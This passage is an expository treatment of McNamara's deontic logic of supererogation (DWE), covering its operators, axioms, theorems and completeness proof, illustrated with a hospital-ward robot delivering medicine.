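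When there are finitely many levels, MI *p* means that *p* is true throughout the lowest acceptable level, and MA *p* means that it is true throughout the highest. The longer formulation covers cases with no lowest or highest level. Suppose the robot also has to wait with the patient after delivering, any wait is acceptable however short, and longer waits are better. Then there is no shortest acceptable wait, and so no lowest acceptable level. If MI *p* meant "*p* is true in all the lowest acceptable worlds", it would hold trivially for every *p*, even a contradiction, because there would be no such worlds.

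McNamara's clause requires only that there be some point such that *p* is true there and at every point below it. "The robot waits for less than a minute" meets this condition, because it is true of the half-minute wait and of everything below it, but "The robot waits for exactly half a minute" does not, because there are shorter waits below any starting point. The same formulation, applied upward, handles cases where the robot could always do a little better.

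If all acceptable worlds are on a single level, the new operators add nothing, because OB, MI and MA are true of exactly the same sentences and everything optional is indifferent (the principle of Moral Rigor). DWE therefore differs from SDL by allowing more than one acceptable level.

### Beyond the call and permissibly suboptimal

Two further notions follow by definition:

- Beyond the call: BC *p* means PE *p* & MI ¬*p*.
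- Permissibly suboptimal: PS *p* means PE *p* & MA ¬*p*.

In 1996, McNamara called BC "supererogatory" and wrote it as SU, though he already suspected that supererogation was not quite the same as doing more than morality demands. In his later work, he reserves "supererogatory" for a notion that also involves praise.

McNamara argues that the two parts of the definition are each necessary and jointly sufficient. They are necessary because whatever goes beyond duty must be permissible, and doing the minimum must exclude it, since otherwise one could do it while doing only the minimum. They are sufficient because, if *p* is permissible and doing the minimum involves ¬*p*, then *p* is false in every acceptable world at or below some level. Any acceptable world where *p* is true must rank above that level, so every permissible way of making *p* true is better than doing the minimum.

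In the example where the robot could always wait for a shorter time, every particular wait is beyond the call. This sounds odd, but it fits the definition's purpose, because the robot could permissibly have done less, however long it waited.

### The ward robot under DWE

The ward has three acceptable levels with two outcomes each, one for each corridor. Level 1 is the minimum and level 3 the maximum.

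| Sentence | Where it is true among the acceptable outcomes | Status in DWE |
|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers the medicine (*d*) | Levels 1, 2 and 3 | Obligatory |
| It takes the left corridor (*l*) | One outcome at each level | Indifferent |
| It stays all night (*s*) | Level 3 | Beyond the call |
| It answers the greeting (*g*) | Levels 2 and 3 | Beyond the call |
| It delivers and ignores the greeting (*d* & ¬*g*) | Level 1 | Permissibly suboptimal |
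| It answers and then leaves (*g* & ¬*s*) | Level 2 | Beyond the call and permissibly suboptimal |

The first three rows agree with ordinary judgement. OB *d* is true for the same reason as in SDL. IN *l* is true because each level has one outcome with the left corridor and one with the right. Staying all night is permissible (PE *s*) because the robot stays in two acceptable outcomes. MI ¬*s* is also true, because the robot stays in neither outcome at level 1. Together, PE *s* and MI ¬*s* give BC *s*.

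The same reasoning applies to the greeting. Answering is permissible, and the robot does not answer at level 1, so BC *g* is true. A one-word reply and a night at the bedside have the same status because BC indicates only that an act exceeds the minimum, not by how much. This matches the wide use of "supererogatory", which includes small courtesies. Someone who thinks that a robot *must* answer a patient would need to move level 1 below the line of acceptability in the model. Level 2 then becomes the minimum, so answering is obligatory and no longer beyond the call.

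The robot may ignore the greeting, but it answers in both of the best outcomes, so ignoring the greeting is permissibly suboptimal. The sentence "The robot may ignore the greeting, but it ought to answer" is a contradiction if OB stands for "ought". Its translation in DWE is PE ¬*g* & MA *g*, which is true in the ward example and equivalent to PS ¬*g*.

"Permissibly suboptimal" is a much milder description than "suberogatory", because it applies to anything permissible that falls short of the best, whether or not it is bad. Not staying all night is also permissibly suboptimal, even for a robot that has delivered the medicine and chatted politely with the patient. The models order worlds but include no point where good ends and bad begins, so DWE cannot single out the rudeness at level 1 as bad.

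A robot that answers and then leaves does more than the minimum and less than the maximum. The sentence *g* & ¬*s* is true only at level 2, so doing the minimum and doing the maximum both exclude it. It is therefore both beyond the call and permissibly suboptimal. *g* on its own is not suboptimal, because the robot also answers at level 3.

McNamara rejects the common assumption that supererogation means doing the best one can, using a case in which two children, Tiny Tim and Tiny Tara, are trapped in different parts of a burning building. The minimum is to run down the block, pull the fire alarm and wait there to direct the firefighters, which rules out going in to rescue either child. Someone who brings out only Tim has clearly done more than the minimum, but it would have been better to go back for Tara as well.

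The ordering also distinguishes two people whom SDL cannot, one with ordinary values and one who ranks level 1 as the best acceptable level and level 3 as the worst. They agree about what is obligatory and what is indifferent. But in a model of the second person's ranking, ignoring the greeting is beyond the call and staying all night is permissibly suboptimal.

### Two results one might question

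MA *s* is true, so if MA means "ought", the robot ought to stay all night and wear out its battery. Many people would hesitate to tell a soldier that he ought to throw himself on a grenade. On McNamara's account, "ought" here expresses what morality recommends, and the agent remains free to do something else. A reader who still finds this too strong can deny that MA means "ought" and take MA *s* to mean only that the best acceptable outcome involves staying, which leaves the truth conditions unchanged.

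The other result is that delivery by the left corridor is not supererogatory in DWE. It was under Chisholm's definition, because that definition included no comparison with the minimum. At level 1, the robot takes the left corridor in one outcome and the right in the other, so doing the minimum does not exclude delivering by the left corridor. The $25 gift to Jones likewise stops being supererogatory, because it is one way of doing the minimum, while a $50 gift still exceeds the minimum.

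But DWE also makes delivery by the left corridor *indifferent*. The robot delivers in every acceptable outcome, so in those outcomes it delivers by the left corridor exactly when it takes the left corridor. This looks wrong, because delivering by the left corridor includes delivering, and it matters a great deal whether the robot delivers. The problem arises because IN considers only acceptable worlds, a restriction McNamara lists among the system's limits. His informal account of indifference covers every level, including the unacceptable ones. On that account, delivery by the left corridor is not indifferent, because it never happens at level 0. The choice of corridor is still indifferent, because the robot can take either corridor at level 0 too.

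### Email, phone or in person

McNamara's standard example has the same three-level structure as the ward example. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Framework for Common Sense Morality in Non-Conflict Contexts*, I have a duty to contact you about some business and can do so by email, by phone or in person, but only in one of these ways. More personal contact is better.

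Suppose I am obligated to contact you, but not by any particular method, and I can email, phone or stop by. Emailing is the minimum and stopping by is the maximum, so in DWE's terms the least I can do is email, and I ought to stop by. Phoning and stopping by are beyond the call because they exceed the minimum. Emailing and phoning are permissibly suboptimal because they fall short of the maximum. Phoning is therefore both beyond the call and permissibly suboptimal. Each method is optional, but none is morally indifferent, whereas wearing black socks is.

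"More than I had to do" would describe a phone call more naturally than "beyond the call of duty", which sounds slightly inflated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the notion similarly, as doing more good than I would have done by doing the minimum.

The example is about actions, but DWE has no operator for action. McNamara reads OB *p* as "it is obligatory for Jane Doe to be such that *p*", which makes the obligation hers without requiring that she bring *p* about herself. If a parent has an obligation that her child does the homework, and the child does it unprompted, the parent has met her obligation without doing anything. Similarly, if the robot's obligation is only that the patient has the medicine, a nurse can fulfil it by bringing the medicine first.

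Some duties must be performed in person. To express them, one can place an agency operator like Chisholm's inside the deontic one, so that OB BA *p* means that the agent must bring *p* about. The ward example does not need this, because *d*, *g* and *s* already describe what the robot itself does.

### Ranking the unacceptable worlds

The table that introduced the ward put level 0 at the bottom, but the DWE model of the ward ranks only levels 1 to 3. A simple extension would rank every world on one scale and set a threshold for acceptability. McNamara asks what would determine the threshold, and whether every world as good as an acceptable one must itself be acceptable.

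He proposes combining two rankings. Suppose, for illustration, that justice determines which worlds are acceptable and social welfare ranks the acceptable ones. Ranking the unacceptable worlds requires both. An agent that is going to do something unjust anyway should still choose the most just option that remains, and a pure welfare ranking might put a less just option higher. A pure justice ranking would leave out differences in welfare between equally unjust worlds. In the combined ranking, *j* is at least as good as *k* if *j* is more just, or if the two are equally just and *j* has at least as much welfare.

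On this proposal, no unacceptable world ranks above an acceptable one. McNamara later allowed unacceptable worlds to rank higher in a paper for *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023). One of his examples is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy person and distributing the organs. Many people think the outcome in which the five patients live is better but that the surgeon must not bring it about. In a model of their view, the best world overall is different from the best acceptable world. McNamara thinks that if the two can differ, "ought" should follow the best acceptable world.

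### Visiting an aunt

The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, carries a short review of *Doing well enough* (1996) whose author doubts that the definition captures supererogation. The reviewer describes three alternatives, from most to least acceptable:

1. I let my aunt know that I am coming, and then go to see her.
2. I stay at home.
3. I turn up at her door without warning.

Only the unannounced visit is unacceptable. Visiting my aunt is permissible because I visit her in the first alternative. The lowest acceptable alternative is not visiting her, so doing the minimum excludes a visit. Visiting her is therefore supererogatory by the definition. The reviewer objects that only an *announced* visit should count as supererogatory, rather than visiting in general.

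The calculation is correct, although DWE also makes the announced visit beyond the call, as the reviewer wants. The question is whether it is acceptable that visiting is beyond the call too. McNamara explains that this depends on whether the *permissible* ways of making *p* true are better than doing the minimum. The only permissible way to visit the aunt is to announce the visit, and that is better than staying at home. PE behaves similarly, since "I may visit my aunt" is true in DWE as long as one kind of visit is acceptable, and its truth does not permit me to turn up unannounced.

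This is only a partial answer, because when people say that an act went beyond duty, they normally imply that it was better than the minimum, and someone who visits the aunt unannounced has done worse than the minimum. McNamara also acknowledges a more general problem. In DWE, if one thing is beyond the call and another is prohibited, doing one or the other is beyond the call. Visiting the aunt is an example, since it means visiting her either announced, which is beyond the call, or unannounced, which is prohibited.

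In his paper in the volume edited by Maranhão and colleagues, McNamara offers a stronger operator, which uses a ranking of all worlds. It is *permissibly beyond the permissible minimum* that *p* when three conditions hold:

- *p* is true in some acceptable world.
- There is an acceptable world *j* such that *p* is false in *j* and in every acceptable world that ranks no higher than *j*.
- Every world where *p* is true, acceptable or not, ranks above *j*.

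The third condition is new, and it excludes visiting the aunt because an unannounced visit ranks below staying at home, which is the only acceptable world without a visit. An announced visit still qualifies, so the new operator matches the reviewer's verdict in both cases.

The ward results in the table depend partly on the assumption that a robot at level 0 neither answers the patient nor stays. Suppose we drop that assumption and add an unacceptable outcome, below level 1, in which the robot answers the greeting but never delivers the medicine. Answering is still beyond the call under the 1996 definition, but not under the stronger one, because a robot can answer and still do worse than the minimum. Delivering the medicine and also answering remains beyond the minimum under both definitions.

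The stronger operator may still apply too widely where an unacceptable world ranks above the minimum. Perhaps my aunt would enjoy an unannounced visit more than no visit, but I have promised never to turn up without warning. If the unannounced visit is unacceptable but ranks above staying at home, visiting her passes the new test again. For such cases, McNamara defines an even stronger operator, which also requires every world where *p* is true to be acceptable.

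## The axioms of Doing Well Enough and what they prove

A DWE model specifies what is true in one situation, such as the ward at night. The axioms show what is true in every such model, and therefore what follows from the concepts alone. McNamara lists the same axioms in his survey essay *Deontic Logic* and in *Doing Well Enough in an Andersonian-Kangerian Framework*. In the table, X stands for OB, MI or MA.

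| Label | Axiom or rule | In plain words | Why it holds in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Every tautology | Propositional logic applies | Every world obeys propositional logic |
| A1 | X(*p* → *q*) → (X *p* → X *q*) | If duty involves both "if *p* then *q*" and *p*, it involves *q*; likewise for the minimum and the maximum | The acceptable worlds form a single ranking (OB does not need this) |
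| A2 | OB *p* → (MI *p* & MA *p*) | Doing the least and doing the best both include doing one's duty | At least one world is acceptable, and only acceptable worlds are ranked |
| A3 | (MI *p* ∨ MA *p*) → PE *p* | Whatever the minimum or the maximum involves is permissible | Every acceptable world is at least as good as itself |
| A4 | IN *p* → IN ¬*p* | If it makes no difference whether *p*, it makes none whether ¬*p* | The condition for IN treats *p* and ¬*p* alike |
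| A5 | IN *p* → (¬MI *p* & ¬MA *p*) | Neither the minimum nor the maximum involves anything indifferent | Every level has a world where *p* is false |
| A6 | (OB(*p* → *q*) & OB(*q* → *r*) & IN *p* & IN *r*) → IN *q* | Whatever lies between two indifferent things is indifferent | Every level has a world where *p* is true and one where *r* is false |
| R1 | From *p* and *p* → *q*, infer *q* | Modus ponens | It preserves truth at every world |
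| R2 | If *p* is a theorem, so is OB *p* | Logical truths count as obligatory | They are true in all acceptable worlds |

A1 requires the most of the ranking. Suppose MI(*p* → *q*) and MI *p* are both true. Then *p* → *q* is true from some acceptable world *j* downward, and *p* is true from some acceptable world *k* downward. Any two acceptable worlds are comparable, so one of *j* and *k* ranks no higher than the other. By transitivity, whatever lies below the lower of the two also lies below the higher. Both sentences are therefore true from the lower world downward, and so is *q*.

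A6 is the least familiar axiom. Ruhr University Bochum's *session 06 exercises*, from a course on deontic logic, call it the Mares Principle and quote McNamara's example. He owes a friend a driving lesson some time in the next few weeks. If he arranges to have the family car on Friday (*p*), he must make the appointment for Friday (*q*), and if he makes the appointment, he must turn up with the car (*r*). Suppose it is indifferent whether he arranges to have the car that day, and also whether he turns up with it. Then every acceptable level has a world where he arranges to have the car, and so makes the appointment, and a world where he does not turn up with it, and so has not made the appointment. Making the appointment is therefore indifferent too.

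The principle fails if we replace OB(*q* → *r*) with OB((*p* & *q*) → *r*). The exercises give a countermodel with two equally good worlds, where *q* is true in both and *p* and *r* are true in only one. In this model, *p* and *r* are indifferent but *q* is obligatory.

A6 also yields the odd result that delivering by the left corridor is indifferent. Since *d* is obligatory, so is *l* → (*d* & *l*), and (*d* & *l*) → *l* is obligatory because it is a tautology. Since *l* is indifferent, A6 then gives IN(*d* & *l*). Anyone who rejects this result has to change both the axiom and the truth condition. One option is to require the two conditionals to be necessary, rather than only true in the acceptable worlds. This would block the argument in the ward example, because *l* → (*d* & *l*) is false at level 0 if the robot takes the left corridor without delivering.

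### SDL three times over

The axioms don't include D, the principle that duties never conflict, because it follows from A2 and A3. If OB *p*, then MI *p* by A2, and so PE *p* by A3. R2 and A2 also extend necessitation to MI and MA, since every theorem is obligatory and everything obligatory belongs to the minimum and the maximum.

A version of D also holds for MI, so the minimum never involves both *p* and ¬*p*. Suppose it did. Since *p* → (¬*p* → (*p* & ¬*p*)) is a tautology, two uses of A1 give MI(*p* & ¬*p*). By A3, *p* & ¬*p* is then permissible. But R2 makes the negation of this contradiction obligatory, so the contradiction is not permissible. The same proof works for MA, so OB, MI and MA each obey all the laws of SDL.

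Indifference implies optionality. If IN *p*, then A5 gives ¬MI *p*, and therefore ¬OB *p* by A2. A4 gives IN ¬*p*, and the same steps lead to ¬OB ¬*p*. The converse is not provable, since staying all night is optional but not indifferent. DWE therefore satisfies Urmson's constraint.

### What follows about acts beyond the call

BC *p* is short for PE *p* & MI ¬*p*. Five results need only a line or two each.

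- **BC *p* → PE *p*.** This is half of the definition.
- **BC *p* → ¬IM *p*.** IM *p* means OB ¬*p*, and PE *p* means ¬OB ¬*p*, so nothing is both beyond the call and prohibited.
- **BC *p* → ¬OB *p*.** From MI ¬*p*, A3 gives PE ¬*p*, which is equivalent to ¬OB *p*.
- **BC *p* → ¬IN *p*.** If *p* were indifferent, so would ¬*p* be, by A4. A5 would then give ¬MI ¬*p*, which contradicts BC *p*.
- **¬(BC *p* & BC ¬*p*).** BC *p* includes MI ¬*p* and BC ¬*p* includes MI *p*, and the minimum cannot involve both.

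If "supererogatory" means BC, the second result implies that a rule against prohibited and supererogatory acts bars a robot from two classes with no acts in common.

Combining an obligatory act with one that is beyond the call gives an act that is also beyond the call. If OB *p* and BC *q*, then BC(*p* & *q*), so delivering the medicine *and* staying all night is beyond the call. This follows because doing the minimum excludes *q* and therefore excludes *p* & *q*. The combination is also permissible, because *q* is true in some acceptable world and *p* is true in all of them.

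A supererogatory act can become impermissible when combined with something that is not a duty. For example, BC *s* is true, but staying all night *without* delivering the medicine is prohibited. Combining a supererogatory act with something else fails to be supererogatory only if the combination is impermissible, because (BC *p* & PE(*p* & *q*)) → BC(*p* & *q*) is a theorem.

BC ¬*p* is equivalent to MI *p* & ¬OB *p*, so not doing *p* is beyond the call exactly when the minimum involves *p* and *p* is not obligatory. Ruhr University Bochum points out an awkward case in McNamara's example of contacting someone by email, by phone or in person. Emailing is the minimum but is not obligatory, so not emailing comes out as beyond the call, even though one can fail to email by doing nothing at all.

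A student on the course suggested adding unacceptable worlds below the minimum and withholding the label from anything true in all of them. Not emailing would then lose the label if nobody emails in any of those worlds. But according to the exercises, someone could send the email and still end up below the minimum by violating some other duty. Not emailing is then false in one of the added worlds, so the new test does not exclude it.

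The objection about visiting an aunt rests on the same problem, which follows from the axioms. Suppose BC *p* and IM *q*. Then ¬*q* is obligatory, so by A2 the minimum excludes *q*. It also excludes *p*, so by A1 it excludes *p* ∨ *q*. Since *p* is permissible, *p* ∨ *q* is too, and BC(*p* ∨ *q*) follows. McNamara calls this the Disjunctive Supererogation Problem in his 2023 paper *Extensions and Variations of the DWE Framework with Applications*. In his example, rescuing a child from a burning building is beyond the call and fanning the flames is prohibited, so it is beyond the call to do one or the other.

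Anyone who keeps the definition of BC and these axioms must accept that result. McNamara's stronger operators avoid it by changing the definition, but he leaves their logic for later work. He does state that if every world at least as good as an acceptable one is itself acceptable, the stronger operators are all equivalent and BC is still weaker than they are.

Each theorem about BC has a counterpart for PS (permissibly suboptimal), because exchanging MI and MA throughout the axioms leaves the list unchanged. For instance, nothing permissibly suboptimal is obligatory, and *p* and ¬*p* are never both permissibly suboptimal. The symmetry also means that no axiom makes the maximum better than the minimum, so the maximum counts as better only because of how people interpret the models. An agent who ranked the acceptable outcomes in reverse order would reason by the same logic.

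### What does not follow

Every theorem is true in every model, so one model where a sentence is false shows that the sentence has no proof. The ward provides most of the models we need.

BC does not carry over to logical consequences. Delivering and staying all night, *d* & *s*, is beyond the call. It implies *d*, but delivering is obligatory and so is not beyond the call. The inference can also fail when the consequence is not obligatory. Staying all night implies staying all night or taking the left corridor, but this disjunction is not beyond the call, because a robot can take the left corridor while doing the minimum.

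Supererogation rightly does not carry over to logical consequences in DWE, and the reason applies well beyond DWE. Suppose that a logic makes tautologies obligatory, as SDL does, and that nothing in it is both obligatory and supererogatory. If supererogation carried over to consequences, a single supererogatory act would make every tautology supererogatory, because everything implies a tautology. Tautologies would then be both obligatory and supererogatory, so the logic could not allow any supererogatory act. An operator for supererogation therefore cannot behave like OB, MI or MA, which all carry over to consequences.

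A proposition can be both BC and PS, as answering and then leaving (*g* & ¬*s*) is. A model in which this happens needs at least three acceptable levels. If the model has finitely many levels, *p* has both statuses only if it is false throughout the lowest and highest acceptable levels and true somewhere in between.

Two acts can each be beyond the call without their combination being so. Answering and then leaving is beyond the call, and so is staying all night, but the robot cannot do both. An act can also be permissible and not required by the minimum without being beyond the call. The robot may take the left corridor, and the minimum does not require it, but taking it is not beyond the call because the minimum does not exclude it.

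### Twelve classes instead of three

SDL sorts everything into obligatory, optional and prohibited, while DWE sorts it into twelve classes. The reason is easiest to see by asking two questions about any *p*: does the minimum involve *p*, ¬*p* or neither, and which of these does the maximum involve? The axioms allow all nine combinations of answers, and the ward has examples of each.

| | MA *p* | MA ¬*p* | Neither |
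|---|---|---|---|
| **MI *p*** | *d* (obligatory); ¬(*g* & ¬*s*) (not obligatory) | *d* & ¬*g* | ¬(*s* & *l*) |
| **MI ¬*p*** | *s* | ¬*d* (prohibited); *g* & ¬*s* (permissible) | *s* & *l* |
| **Neither** | *s* ∨ *l* | ¬*s* & *l* | *l* (indifferent); *l* ∨ (*g* & ¬*s*) (not indifferent) |

Three of the nine cells contain two classes each, which brings the total to twelve. Something can belong to both the minimum and the maximum without being obligatory, if it is false at a level in between. In the ward example, answering and then leaving (*g* & ¬*s*) is permissible, although both the minimum and the maximum exclude it. Its negation, ¬(*g* & ¬*s*), therefore belongs to both without being obligatory.

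With ¬*d* excluded, the middle row contains everything beyond the call, and the middle column contains everything permissibly suboptimal. They overlap in one class, which contains *g* & ¬*s*.

The bottom right cell shows why IN needs its own axioms. The example is the sentence "the robot takes the left corridor, or it answers and then leaves". At levels 1 and 3 it is true in one outcome and false in the other, so neither extreme settles it. At level 2 it is true in both outcomes, so it is not indifferent. McNamara uses the term "polarity indifference" for the weaker condition, which requires only that the extremes leave *p* open. This condition is definable from MI and MA, but IN is not.

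### Completeness

Mares and McNamara (1997), in *Supererogation in deontic logic*, axiomatised three versions of the semantics and named the strongest DWE. They proved that DWE is sound, meaning that every theorem is true at every world of every DWE model, and complete, meaning that every sentence true at all those worlds is a theorem. So any sentence about the minimum, the maximum, duty and indifference has either a proof from the axioms or a countermodel.

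To prove soundness, one checks each axiom and rule, as in the last column of the first table. To prove completeness, logicians usually build a single model whose worlds are maximal consistent sets of sentences. Such a set contains either *q* or ¬*q* for every sentence *q*, and no contradiction follows from it. If a sentence *t* is not a theorem, ¬*t* is consistent, and one can enlarge it to a maximal consistent set *i*. If the model makes a sentence true at a world exactly when that world contains it, then *t* is false at *i*, so the model is a countermodel to *t*.

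In SDL one only has to choose the acceptable worlds, which are the sets that contain *q* whenever *i* contains OB *q*. DWE also needs a ranking, which one can build as follows.

1. The lowest level consists of the sets that contain *q* whenever *i* contains MI *q*. The highest level does the same with MA. By A2 these worlds are all acceptable, and by A4 and A5 each indifferent sentence is true in some worlds of each level and false in others.
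2. A level in between contains all the acceptable worlds, so that the model leaves none out. If a world belongs on several levels, we put a copy of it on each.
3. For each *q* that is *not* indifferent at *i*, we add a level where *q* has the same truth value throughout while every indifferent sentence still goes both ways.

Step 3 is the hard one, and it is where A6 earns its place. Try the level of all acceptable worlds where *q* is true. It works unless *q* settles some indifferent matter, which means that OB(*q* → *r*) is true for some indifferent *r*. Now try the acceptable worlds where *q* is false. They work unless ¬*q* settles some indifferent matter, which by contraposition and A4 means that OB(*p* → *q*) is true for some indifferent *p*. If both attempts failed, A6 would make *q* indifferent, and we assumed that it was not. So one of the two levels always works. (If nothing at all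 is indifferent at *i*, either level will do as long as it is not empty.)

This model always has a lowest and a highest level, although DWE does not require them. This fits McNamara's observation that requiring a best acceptable world makes no new sentences valid. In the earlier example of the robot for which any wait is acceptable, however short, the minimum involves waiting, and also waiting for less than a minute, less than half a minute, and so on. No wait satisfies all of these conditions, but for any finite number of them there is a wait that does. A proof uses only finitely many sentences, so it cannot depend on whether a single wait satisfies them all.

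McNamara describes the study of DWE's formal properties as slow and piecemeal, and his paper tries an indirect approach. It replaces the ranking with an operator for necessity and three constants, meaning that morality's demands are met, that they are met minimally, and that they are met in the best way. MI *p* then means that, necessarily, if the demands are met minimally, *p*. Obligation is defined the same way, following Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger's older reduction of deontic logic. McNamara can then use standard methods to prove soundness and completeness for 25 combinations of axioms at once, and he gets further results by adding the usual axioms for necessity. However, the only kind of indifference the translation can express is polarity indifference.

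### A slip in a derived clause

The MaRDI portal's review of *Supererogation in deontic logic* (1998) points out an oversight on page 403. Mares and McNamara define "supererogatory" there as BC and then work out its truth condition from those of PE and MI. By that definition, BC *p* requires an acceptable world *x* where *p* is true and an acceptable world *y* such that *p* is false at *y* and everywhere below it. The published clause also requires *y* to rank no higher than *x*. The reviewer objects that this extra requirement follows from the definition only if one assumes more about the ranking, such as that any two acceptable worlds are comparable. The paper introduces that assumption only in its eighth section.

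Comparability supplies the missing step, since either *x* ranks no higher than *y* or *y* ranks no higher than *x*. The first is impossible because *p* is true at *x* but false at *y* and everywhere below it. So *y* ranks below *x*, as the clause requires. The same argument fills the same gap in the clause for permissibly suboptimal. The reviewer also found a missing negation sign in these two clauses and in the one for indifference. Mares told the reviewer that none of this affects the completeness proof.

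The error is small, but it shows how much BC depends on outcomes being comparable. Suppose two frightened patients need company and the robot must sit with exactly one of them. Neither outcome is better than the other, and they are not equally good either. Let *p* be "the robot sits with the first patient". In the outcome where it sits with the second, *p* is false, and no acceptable outcome ranks below that one. So MI ¬*p* is true, and since *p* is permissible, BC *p* is true. By the same reasoning, BC ¬*p* is true. The robot therefore goes beyond the call whichever patient it sits with, even though neither option is worse than the other.

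Here MI *p* and MI ¬*p* are both true, but MI(*p* & ¬*p*) is false, so A1 fails for the minimum. McNamara replaces A1 with a weaker axiom for models of this kind:

OB(*p* → *q*) → (X *p* → X *q*).

If the minimum involves *p*, and *q* holds in every acceptable world where *p* does, then the minimum still involves *q*. But if the minimum involves *p* and also involves *q*, it no longer follows that it involves *p* ∧ *q*. Most of the results about BC still hold. Whatever is beyond the call is still permissible, not obligatory and not indifferent, because those proofs never combine two claims about the minimum. The Disjunctive Supererogation Problem also remains, because ¬*q* is obligatory in that case. The principle that *p* and ¬*p* are never both beyond the call no longer holds.

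One repair is to adopt the mistaken clause as the definition. Neither choice of patient is then beyond the call, because neither outcome ranks above the other. Another repair uses a distinction that Xavier Parent draws in the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Gabbay, Horty and colleagues (2021). An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other, and *maximal* if no other is strictly better. When some options are incomparable, there may be several maximal ones and none that is optimal. Applied to the bottom of the ranking instead of the top, this distinction suggests that MI *p* should mean "*p* is true in every acceptable world that has no acceptable world worse than it". Both of the robot's choices meet that description, so the minimum involves neither, and A1 holds again. But this definition goes wrong when every acceptable world has a worse acceptable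 one, a case that McNamara's clause handles well.

Comparability is a strong assumption about morality. It requires, for instance, that whenever one outcome has more honesty and another has more kindness, either one is better or they are equally good. Parent adds that moral philosophers and economists have also questioned transitivity, and A1 for MI and MA relies on both assumptions.

### When duties conflict

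The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents DWE as a framework for "non-conflict contexts". Suppose the robot has a duty to bring each of two patients medicine by midnight but can reach only one in time. If both duties stand, no outcome is acceptable. Every sentence is then obligatory, as in SDL without seriality. But MI *p* and MA *p* require at least one acceptable world, so both are false for every *p*, and A2 fails. Nothing is permissible, so nothing is beyond the call, even if the robot reaches one patient and sits with her until morning.

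McNamara avoids this by letting OB cover only overriding duties. The robot's overriding duty is then to bring one of the two patients the medicine, and staying until morning can be beyond the call. In *Extensions and Variations of the DWE Framework with Applications* he adds that this is the natural setting for DWE's new notions, since they mostly concern what is optional once the overriding duties are fixed. A logic of duties that can truly conflict would have to drop A2 or A3, or stop treating PE *p* as ¬OB ¬*p*. A2 is the more likely one to drop, since it is hard to see how someone could do the least that is permissible when nothing is permissible.

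### What a rival logic would have to keep

Chisholm's 1963 scheme, as McNamara formalised it, has no ranking of outcomes and no equivalent of A1 or R2, but it still proves that whatever is supererogatory is permissible, not obligatory and not indifferent. These three principles are the most plausible candidates for inclusion in any logic of supererogation. An operator that applied to a duty would not mean "beyond duty", and one that applied to an indifferent choice, such as which corridor to take, would bring back the confusion that Urmson's critics and defenders have argued over since 1958. A logic of supererogation must also give logically equivalent sentences the same status. Chisholm's logic assumes this, and in DWE it follows from A1, A6 and R2.

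The ban on *p* and ¬*p* both being supererogatory is less secure. Chisholm's definitions imply it, because a supererogatory act is good and its omission is neutral, but in DWE it depends on comparability. Someone who believes in incomparable outcomes can still keep the ban, because under the redefinitions of BC and MI above, neither choice of patient is beyond the call.

The axioms that connect MI with PE and OB are specific to DWE's analysis of going beyond duty as exceeding a minimum. The half of A3 that makes the minimum permissible is the hardest of these to give up, because without it one could not prove that whatever is beyond the call is not obligatory. If the least one could do were forbidden, doing more might be one's duty.

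## Adding praise and blame to duty

The 2006 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement on DWE defines "it is supererogatory that *p*", or SU *p*, as PE *p* & MI ¬*p*. The 2010 version keeps the formula but labels it BC, for "beyond the call". It also keeps the example of emailing, phoning or stopping by, but now calls phoning and stopping by "beyond the call of duty" and remarks that philosophers often say "supererogatory" instead. McNamara, who wrote both versions, had decided in between that the two terms mean different things, because calling an act supererogatory also means saying something about the person who does it.

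McNamara calls notions used to evaluate agents "aretaic", from the Greek word for excellence. The main ones are praiseworthiness and blameworthiness, and DWE can express neither.

### More than duty, without praise

McNamara's *Supererogation, Inside and Out* (2011) describes a man who rescues an infant from a burning building because he wants to blow up a school bus and thinks the plans for it are hidden in the infant's diapers. By rescuing the child, he does more good than he has to, but nobody would praise him for it.

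A less lurid example is a Pharisee who always does the bare minimum. He has promised a man 14 pounds of wheat, but misremembers the amount as 15 and hands that over. He too has done more good than he had to, though he would demand the extra pound back if he found out.

Both acts are beyond the call, but neither is supererogatory if supererogation requires praise. McNamara admits that this condition is close to a stipulation, since "supererogatory" is a technical term with hardly any ordinary use. Some philosophers reject the condition, and they could go on calling both acts supererogatory. But exceeding one's duty would still differ from deserving praise. We can usually tell that an option would exceed someone's duty without knowing why she might take it, whereas we need to know something about her motives to predict that she would deserve praise.

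### Ranking what reflects on an agent

In *Toward a framework for agency, inevitability, praise and blame* (2000), McNamara complained that neither ethics nor deontic logic had much systematic work on praise and blame. He combined a logic of praise and blame with a logic of obligation in *Praise, Blame, Obligation, and Beyond* (2008) and expanded the result in *Praise, Blame, Obligation, and DWE* (2011).

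Each model concerns one agent. At any world, some worlds are consistent with her abilities, and at least one of those satisfies every demand on her. OB *p* is true when *p* holds in all the worlds that are consistent with her abilities and satisfy every demand. OB therefore satisfies SDL, and PE, IM and OP have their usual definitions.

Praise and blame come from a separate ranking. DWE ranks worlds, but here the model ranks *propositions*, by how well they reflect on the agent all things considered. The ranking is transitive and includes only propositions that are consistent with her abilities. Its zero point is the tautology, written ⊤. That the robot either stays or does not stay can reflect neither well nor badly on anyone. The definitions are then short:

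- Praiseworthy: PW *p* means that *p* ranks above ⊤.
- Blameworthy: BW *p* means that *p* ranks below ⊤.
- Neutral: AN *p* means that *p* ranks level with ⊤.
- Aretaically indifferent: AI *p* means AN *p* & AN ¬*p*.

It follows that nothing is both praiseworthy and blameworthy. AI *p* implies AI ¬*p*, but AN *p* does not imply AN ¬*p*. For example, not doing something wonderful may be neutral even though doing it would not be neutral.

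McNamara adds two assumptions to represent the traditional account of supererogation. The first is that any two propositions in the ranking are comparable, so each is praiseworthy, blameworthy or neutral. He is not sure of this, since an act might deserve praise on one ground and blame on another, with no way to weigh one against the other. The second is that *p* and ¬*p* are never both praiseworthy and never both blameworthy.

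Praise can't carry over to an act's logical consequences. Suppose someone can save Tiny Tim or Tiny Tara but not both, and saving either would be praiseworthy. Saving Tara implies not saving Tim. If praise carried over, both saving Tim and not saving him would be praiseworthy, which contradicts the second assumption.

### Twenty-one classes

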